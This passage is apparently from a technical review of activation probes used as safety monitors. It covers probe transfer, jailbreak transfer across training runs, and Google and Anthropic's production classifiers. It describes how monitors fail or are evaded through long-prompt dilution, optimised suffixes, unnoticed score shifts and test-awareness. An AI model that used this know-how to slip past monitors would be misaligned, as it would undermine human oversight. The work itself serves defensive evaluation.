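Models differ in whether they give in to pressure from the user, whereas the harmfulness of a request doesn't depend on which model receives it. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 on the model they were trained on to 0.62 on another, and that of difference-in-means probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

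Some of the loss occurs because the models behave differently. Alpman and Altun separated this from the effect of the map. On prompts where the user pushes back on the model's answer, they first left each difference-in-means probe on its own model but scored it against the other model's behaviour, which lowered the average AUROC from 0.913 to 0.800. Moving the probe to the other model lowered it only slightly further, to 0.798, so a perfect map would have recovered almost none of the loss. However, the map accounted for 69 percent of the loss on the full set of prompts, and for about half of the logistic probes' loss on the prompts with pushback.

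Probes can transfer between models even when the labels depend on the model. Sadeghi and Becker trained probes to predict whether a model would fail all six attempts to answer a factual question correctly. When applied to a different model, the probes kept 89 to 96 percent of the advantage of probes trained on that model. The questions that the models failed overlapped moderately, and in most failures the model declined to answer.

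### Weak models, long documents and evasion

Probes can also fail when the new model is bad at the task. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. Llama-3.2-3B chose the right one of two TruthfulQA answers only 56 percent of the time. Probes from other models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on it, though its own probe worked well. On MMLU, a probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.948, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. A probe moved the other way scored 0.505, compared with 0.682 for the smaller model's own probe.

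Transfer can fail even when the target model contains the information the probe needs. Transferred probes for predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. Bakker and Louizos also found no measure of the anchors' geometry that reliably predicted which transfers would fail, so an operator without labels may not notice a failure.

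Alpman and Altun's rotated probes scored only 0.72 to 0.76 on documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden injections. Native probes trained on the same short texts scored 0.77, so changing the model caused little of the drop in score. A classifier that only counted words scored higher, at 0.84.

Deliberate evasion weakened the rotated probes more than native ones. An attacker who could try 20 suffixes lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the rotated probe then caught 50 percent of attacks. Combining probes from four layers raised this to 64 percent, compared with 83 percent for a native probe.

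### Setting the threshold again

The operator also has to set the threshold again on the new model, and the false-alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to set it. Alpman and Altun first used harmless prompts from a dataset about prompt injection and chose the threshold that 5 percent of them exceeded. On XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous, the false-alarm rate was 31 percent. It was 27 percent for native probes, so most of the error came from calibrating on the wrong kind of prompts.

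They then set the threshold on a random half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and tested it on the other half. The median false-alarm rate was 5.0 percent. This would happen with almost any detector, since the two halves come from the same source, so the better test is how many unsafe prompts the detector catches at that threshold:

| Probe | Unsafe prompts caught, transferred | Unsafe prompts caught, native |
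|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 81.1% | 86.0% |
| Logistic | 50.7% | 80.5% |

The rotated difference-in-means probe missed 19 percent of unsafe prompts, about a third more than the native probe's 14 percent, even though their AUROCs were nearly the same. The false-alarm rate also varied with the sample. With only 125 prompts to set the threshold, the rate exceeded 10 percent in about one in twenty splits.

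### How many labels does transfer save?

Alpman and Altun also trained native probes on small numbers of labelled examples to estimate how many the probes needed to match the rotated difference in means. They needed four or fewer on XSTest, about 19 on hh-rlhf, about 21 on TruthfulQA and about 57 on MATH-500. These estimates are rough, and another run gave about six for XSTest and 13 for TruthfulQA.

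For harmfulness, transfer saves very little labelling. An operator who has lost the original training data can write a handful of harmful and harmless requests, run them through the new model and get a probe about as good as the rotated one. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. Combining the rotated probe with a few new labels clearly beat both alternatives on only one of the four tasks. Transfer is more useful for properties that take a lot of work to label, but the labels for some of these may depend on the model's own behaviour, and transfer is less reliable in those cases.

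## If models share the direction, do the same jailbreaks work on them?

Two models can refuse by the same mechanism and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Whether a model refuses depends on how far a prompt's activation lies along its refusal direction, and the earlier layers of two models can place the same prompt differently. Suppose models A and B both refuse any prompt that scores above 2 on their refusal direction, and a rotation carries A's direction exactly onto B's:

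| Prompt | Score in A | Score in B | Result in A | Result in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 5 | refuses | refuses |
| Role-play attack | 1 | 3 | complies | refuses |
| Encoding attack | 3 | 1 | refuses | complies |
| Optimised suffix | 1 | 1 | complies | complies |

Ablating the direction would stop refusals in both models, yet the role-play works only on A and the encoding only on B.

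Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. A refusal direction from one pretraining run usually works in a model from another run once it is rotated, but the two models are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks.

### Same training data, different weak points

Their main experiment used base models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 training datasets. For each dataset, they took three one-billion-parameter models with different pretraining seeds. They made two chat models from each, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 chat models. Each chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the WildGuard classifier labeled each reply as a refusal or not. A prompt's success rate on a model is the share of coherent replies that were not refusals.

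If the same prompts tend to work on two models, the models' success rates are highly correlated across prompts. But 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate. When the true rate is 50 percent, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20}$, or about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore measured how well each model's odd-numbered replies agreed with its even-numbered ones. From this they estimated a reliability $\rho$ for each model and divided it out:

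$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}} .$$

In one group of twelve models, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for models from the same run, and from 0.767 to 0.811 for models from different runs. The averages over all 150 models are nearly the same:

| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Correlation of template rankings |
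|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% | 0.98 |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 61% | 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% | 0.71 |

Here, a reliable jailbreak is a prompt that succeeds at least nine times in ten. The last column ranks 91 attack templates that people wrote.

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation between models' jailbreak success rates by 0.173, and changing the dataset as well lowered it by another 0.032. Models from the same run had the highest correlation in all 25 datasets. The dataset seemed to matter more for how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for about 49 percent of the variance in models' average success rates, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run. However, these shares are very uncertain, and their order reversed with a second judge.

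The best attack also changed between runs. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model in 67 percent of comparisons within the same run, but in only 27 percent of comparisons between different runs on the same data. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed 2 percent of the time within a run and 25 percent of the time between runs.

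Reusing the seed makes two models' weak points only slightly more similar. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same initial weights and data order. GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable, so two runs from one seed have slightly different weights after the first training step. By the end, each repeat's weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed. After safety training, jailbreak success rates on the original and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset.

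### Limits of the experiment

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. In an audit of 383 replies, it classified 55 percent as non-refusals, while human labellers classified only 30 percent that way. These errors could inflate the correlation between models from the same run, because those models produce similar replies and WildGuard may misclassify them in the same way.

To check, two members of the research team labelled 1,200 replies from four models without knowing which model had written them. With these labels, the average correlation was 0.635 within a run and 0.479 between runs. Both figures are lower than the main results partly because they use only three replies per prompt and have no noise correction. The difference of 0.156 has a 95 percent interval of 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect probably isn't an artefact of the judge, but its size is uncertain.

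The models are also far smaller than the ones most people use. The difference between same-run and different-run correlations persisted at all three sizes. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion.

The claim that the pretraining run matters most holds only when the safety training stays fixed. Chang and colleagues retrained some of the models with other public safety data. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models from different runs with the same safety data.

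Most of this drop came from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks that language models wrote from tactics people had used. The correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on the human-written templates. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement did not, so the first set of models had been trained on similar attacks.

### How much do two runs have in common?

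With a correlation of 0.811, two runs still have a lot in common, sharing about 66 percent of the variance in success rates. When Chang and colleagues took the 10 percent of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run with the same data, the prompts worked 93 percent as often. Only about 0.2 percent of cases were complete reversals, where a prompt succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on one model and at most 10 percent of the time on the other.

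However, much of this agreement has a simple source. Some templates are strong against almost any model, and some requests are easy to get answered. Chang and colleagues separated these effects on 1,212 prompts, each of which combines one of the 91 templates with one of 300 requests. For each model, they split the success rate of template $t$ with request $q$ into

$$s_{tq} = c + a_t + b_q + e_{tq},$$

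where $c$ is a constant, $a_t$ is the template's general strength, $b_q$ is how easy the request is to get answered, and $e_{tq}$ is what remains for that particular combination. The correlation of the remainders was 0.946 for models from the same run but 0.421 for different runs on the same data, and 0.365 when the datasets differed too. Two runs therefore agree fairly well on which templates and requests are generally effective, and much less on which combinations work unusually well.

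These remainders and the other details of a model's success rates are distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched each of 75 models to the most similar model in a second set, which contained one model from each run. The match was correct every time with 3,211 prompts, and 98 percent of the time with 50 prompts chosen at random.

Agreement was lower with OLMo-2-1B, a released model with the same kind of safety training but different pretraining. Its correlation with the 150 models averaged 0.636, so the correlation between two models can fall below 0.779.

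### Do similar models share more jailbreaks?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways. They used 20 chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless Alpaca prompts through every model and recorded the last token's activation 80 percent of the way through the network. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in two models, their similarity is

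$$J = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|} .$$

Rotating or uniformly scaling a model's activations doesn't change which ones are neighbours, so the measure can compare two models without a map that aligns their activations. Two models with unrelated neighbours would score about 0.005.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer with 10,329 prompts, made by combining 33 kinds of attack with 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength is the average score of the source model's replies, and the prompt succeeds on the target model if at least one of the target's replies scores 0.5 or more. The transfer AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails. For each pair of models, they averaged the two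 AUROCs obtained by using each model once as the source.

Pairs with high similarity never had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer. Similarity on harmless prompts seems to be sufficient for good transfer, at least among these models, but not necessary. The relation looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there are only six of those, and three are Llamas with 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues present the relation as a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. They chose the depth of 80 percent because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it would at a depth fixed in advance.

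Models in the same family often share training data and safety training, and either could make both their activations and their weak points similar. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity by distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model's replies. They paired models from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would still refuse after training. The training data contained none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

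Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14 in all three pairs. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, which means the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, both in the fixed set of attacks and among new suffixes that Angell and colleagues optimised against the student.

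The experiment is better evidence of a causal link than the scatter plot, but other explanations remain. The refusals in the training data may have made the students harder to jailbreak. Only generally strong attacks would then work well on the students, and these would tend to work on any model, including the teacher. Testing the same attacks on an unrelated model would show whether transfer improved specifically to the teacher. Part of the rise in similarity may also be specific to Alpaca, because the students trained on the same collection of prompts that Angell and colleagues used to measure similarity.

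Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit shared representations and are not quirks of individual models. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that both descriptions are partly right. Any agreement between two models on which prompts are strong raises transfer AUROC, so with 33 very different attacks, a pair can score high mainly because the same kinds of attack work on both. The remainders in Chang and colleagues' analysis are closer to quirks of individual models. Measuring neighbour overlap in the 150 small models would show whether similarity also predicts agreement on these remainders.

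### The same direction with different scores

Successful attacks often work by lowering a prompt's score on the refusal direction. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that an optimised suffix lowered the scores of harmful requests to near those of harmless ones, while a random suffix left them high. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that how far a suffix shifts a prompt away from refusal was the strongest suffix-related predictor of transfer across models.

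Two models that share the direction will still have different weak points if the same attack lowers the score more in one than in the other. Chang and colleagues tested this on pairs of models from different pretraining runs. At layer 13 and the last token, a prompt tended to succeed less often on the model that gave it the higher score. The differences in score and success rate had a correlation of −0.575 over 72 pairs. They had picked this layer and token using an earlier set of models, so the result isn't just the best of many comparisons on the same data.

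They then changed the scores directly. Call the two models M and O. Let $z_M$ and $z_O$ be a prompt's scores on each model's own refusal direction, standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within that model. While M answered the prompt, they changed its activation to

$$h' = h + \sigma_M\,(z_O - z_M)\,\hat v_M ,$$

where $\hat v_M$ is M's refusal direction at unit length and $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of M's original scores. This gives the prompt the same relative score in M as it has in O. The only thing taken from O is one number per prompt.

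In the first three pairs, the correlation between the two models' success rates rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Over all twelve pairs, the edit closed 49 percent of the gap between the original correlation and the correlation within a single run. It changed which prompts worked on M but hardly changed M's average success rate. When Chang and colleagues assigned O's scores to the wrong prompts, the models' success rates became much less alike. An edit at layer 11, at the second-to-last token, closed only 3 percent of the gap.

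This is strong evidence that differences in scores cause about half of the difference in weak points, at least for these models, which all come from one dataset. The other half could come from other refusal directions or differences at other layers.

### Predicting one model's weak points from another's

A shared refusal direction therefore isn't enough to predict which jailbreaks will work on a second model. The prediction also requires each prompt's score in that model, which means running the prompt through it. Anyone who can do that can also let the model answer and see whether the jailbreak works.

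A record of successful attacks on the first model is more useful, but incomplete. Between two runs on the same data, 61 percent of reliable jailbreaks carry over. The comparison is symmetric, so about 39 percent of the reliable jailbreaks on the new model would be missing from the first model's list. A developer who wants to find most of the new model's weak points therefore has to test that model. The gap matters less to an attacker, who needs only one working jailbreak and can start with the strongest ones from another model.

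Predictions should be easier when the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B's chat model predicted which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version not used in training the probes, with about 75 percent accuracy. But the drop to 0.558 when the safety data changed means that even a shared pretraining run does not guarantee accurate predictions, so developers should repeat jailbreak tests when they change the safety training.

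## What does this mean for monitors that read activations?

Google and Anthropic both run probes on the activations of models that serve the public. These monitors score a conversation while the model processes it. Depending on the score, the system lets the conversation continue, blocks the reply or passes the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier.

Linear probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they need little extra compute. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a dot product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in a model with $L = 46$ layers and $d = 4096$ coordinates per activation, a probe that reads every layer needs about $2Ld \approx 377{,}000$ arithmetic operations per token. It estimates that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times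 as many. Anthropic reports that its first generation of jailbreak classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

### Google's probes and long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations halfway through the network, and their 3,175 training examples included no long prompts. The researchers then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in production.

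The probes differ mainly in how they turn the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of a prompt's tokens into one score:

- The mean probe averages $w^\top h_j$ over all tokens.
- The moving-average probe computes $m_j = \tfrac12 w^\top h_j + \tfrac12 m_{j-1}$ at each token and keeps the highest value.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens and learns the weights.
- MultiMax uses several learned vectors $v_k$, takes each one's highest score at any token, and adds these up: $\sum_k \max_j v_k^\top y_j$, where $y_j$ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it.
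- The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
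| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The mean probe fails on long prompts because averaging over many harmless tokens dilutes the signal from the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Learned weights help, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the signal. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the request has 99 percent of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 1 percent in the long one.

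Taking the highest score creates the opposite problem, false alarms, because a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores that high, independently of the others, a 100-token prompt has a 0.01 percent chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59 percent chance. The rolling-window probe reduces both problems. The rest of the prompt can't dilute a request within a ten-token window, and averaging inside the window smooths out isolated high scores.

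Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations for a million tokens take so much memory that the researchers had to build a system to load them in pieces. The rolling-window probe came close to this accuracy without any long training prompts. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search through about 2,500 designs. The best one missed 4.8 percent of long attacks, but the search had used some long prompts as feedback, so this is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts alone.

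The long prompts all use code as padding, so the repaired probe might do worse on long legal documents or months of chat history. The rolling-window probe also missed 26 percent of attacks that build up over several turns, compared with 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 41 of the training examples were conversations with several turns.

In separate tests on Gemma-2 9B, an attention probe matched the best new design (median AUROC 0.983 for both) when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. An ordinary benchmark could therefore have missed the weakness that let 88 percent of long attacks through.

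### Combining a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues then let the probe decide only when its score was very low or very high, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the prompts in between. With two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the rule for a score $s$ is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & s \le \tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s \ge \tau_2 .\end{cases}$$

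This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It was lowest when the system sent 8 percent of prompts to Flash, and sending more raised the error.

Adding a weaker detector to a stronger one can improve accuracy because the two make different mistakes. The probe flagged half as many hard negatives as Flash but missed twice as many multi-turn attacks. However, the confidence intervals overlap at most settings, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

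### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic trains its jailbreak classifiers on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could do some of the classifiers' work. They trained detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and measured detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent.

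A mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which takes about 0.6 percent as much compute to run as the guarded model. A probe that used a moving average beat a classifier that takes about 2 percent as much. When this probe was the first filter in front of the largest classifier, it cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. In Google's tests, the moving average flagged 14 percent of long harmless prompts, so its success here may depend on prompt length.

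The 2026 system reads the user's prompt and the model's reply together, since a reply can look harmless without the prompt. The probe has to judge the reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weighted the training error at token $t$ by

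$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u}} .$$

A token where $\bar z_t = 4$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one where $\bar z_t = -4$. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

The probe missed roughly 1.4 percent of harmful replies in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. It did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless science questions. The probe did best when it used activations from every layer of the model. Combining it with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's.

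In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the full system refused 0.05 percent. The refusal rate includes correct refusals, but if harmful exchanges are rare, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05 percent.

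| System | Extra compute, last generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

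The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves compute. The system with the probe refuses slightly more traffic than the one with two ordinary classifiers. It has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, particularly because no one found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions, but it can't show that the probe made the system more robust.

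### Translating activations into text

A probe looks for one property that its developers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a more open-ended tool. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output.

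The descriptions can be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, because developers may lose the ability to catch problems by reading what a model writes. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

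Like a probe, a monitor built on such descriptions would probably be tied to one model, because the two copies learn from that model's activations. A new model would presumably need a newly trained pair.

### A cheap filter or false reassurance?

The production results support using a probe as a first filter that needs little compute. False alarms do little harm at this stage because another classifier checks them. In Anthropic's system, about 110 exchanges go to the second stage for each one that the system refuses. A probe that reacts partly to topic or phrasing can still be useful as a first filter if harmful exchanges also score highly.

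Misses are more serious, because the second classifier only receives the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 95 percent of attacks, the system can't catch more than 95 percent, however good the second classifier is.

The argument that probes give false reassurance is strongest when a probe works alone or when its developers test it on familiar prompts. Google's mean probe missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of long ones. *False Sense of Security* reports similar drops in performance on unfamiliar datasets. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the broader criticism that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Attackers who know how a detector works can often weaken it, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their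 techniques do little to prevent this.

On balance, the evidence supports probes as one layer among several. It doesn't support relying on a probe alone to block dangerous requests.

Developers can also monitor for misuse without a probe, by asking the model itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Unlike a probe, self-assessment doesn't require developers to refit a direction when they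 change models.

### Replacing the model

If an operator replaces a model with a further-trained version of it, Tsatsos's results suggest that the old harmfulness probe can stay in use while the operator fits a new one. A monitor that reads the refusal direction needs a new direction sooner, because further training changes how models refuse. If the new model comes from a different pretraining run, the operator has to refit the probe or transfer it with an alignment map.

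Refitting a probe is often easy if the operator has kept the labelled texts. Google's training set of 3,175 examples would take little time to process, and Anthropic's probe did no better with more than about a quarter of the available data. A probe design that works on long prompts without being trained on them also avoids the 22-fold cost of long training data each time the model changes.

Stored exchanges need more care than stored prompts, because another model may have written the replies. The labels remain valid, but the new model may phrase harmful answers differently, so the operator should at least add some of the new model's replies to the test set.

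The threshold needs resetting even when the old direction still works. The harmless prompts used to reset it should come from the operator's own traffic, because a threshold set on conversations from elsewhere, even realistic ones, can produce a different refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, those systems refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent.

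Low false-alarm rates also require a lot of traffic to calibrate. If $n$ harmless exchanges set the threshold for a target rate $p$, the relative error in the rate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} .$$

An operator needs about 1,900 exchanges to keep this error near 10 percent when the target flag rate is 5 percent, but about 200,000 when it is 0.05 percent. At the lower rate, even rare attacks in the calibration traffic can distort the result. If 0.03 percent of exchanges are attacks and all of them score above the threshold, they make up more than half of the flagged exchanges. Someone therefore has to review the highest-scoring exchanges before treating the sample as harmless.

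A system that combines scores also has to preserve their scale. If a probe's outputs doubled in size on a new model, its effective weight in Anthropic's formula would rise from 0.55 to 1.10, while the classifier's would stay at 0.45. The probe would then dominate decisions that the developers meant the two to share almost evenly.

A shift in the probe's scores can also go unnoticed. If the scores rise, the probe escalates more exchanges and costs go up. If they fall, costs drop and the system refuses fewer people, which looks like an improvement even if attacks are getting through. Operators can watch for unexplained changes in the escalation rate, but they also need to run known attacks through the new system to see whether the probe still escalates them.

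### Choosing the tests

A useful test set differs from the training data in the same ways that real traffic will. Testing on unfamiliar prompts means leaving whole datasets out of training, as Fomin did. Kramár and colleagues also set their thresholds on different kinds of data from those in the final test.

Hard negatives should match what the service's users legitimately ask. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, 6.7 percent of harmless short questions about cybersecurity and 11.5 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about it. The false positive rate might be near 0.7 percent for a general chatbot, but it could be ten times as high for a company that serves security professionals.

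Tests of monitors on long inputs should place the same harmful request at the beginning, middle and end of the prompt, as in Google's tests, and surround it with text that resembles the long documents users submit. Harmless documents of the same length are just as important, because several of the probes that caught nearly all long attacks also flagged many harmless long prompts.

Each language needs its own test with hard negatives. Such negatives revealed failures in Amharic that Balani and Panda's easy negatives had hidden. Anthropic's 2025 training data included prompts in many languages, which may help, but an average score across all languages could hide a failure in one language.

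Operators also need to look for new jailbreaks after replacing a model, and automation could make this search easier to repeat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists as completed the company's goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared the method with the participants on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

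### When to carry a probe over

Transferring a probe to an unrelated model makes sense mainly when the operator has no labelled texts and new labels would be expensive, which is rarely the case for harmfulness.

Large developers have even less reason to carry probes over, because they can label data automatically. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the probe's training data. Their probe also reads every layer, which makes it harder to transfer. Alpman and Altun rotated probes that each read a single layer, so their results may not apply to a probe that reads them all, especially if the two models have different numbers of layers.

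A transferred probe could still be useful to an operator who has to switch models quickly. They could use it while they fit and test a new probe, as long as they set the transferred probe's threshold using the new model's traffic.

An operator with neither labels nor an old probe can look for individual neurons that already respond to harmful text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this using automated descriptions of what makes each neuron fire. The neurons they found generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
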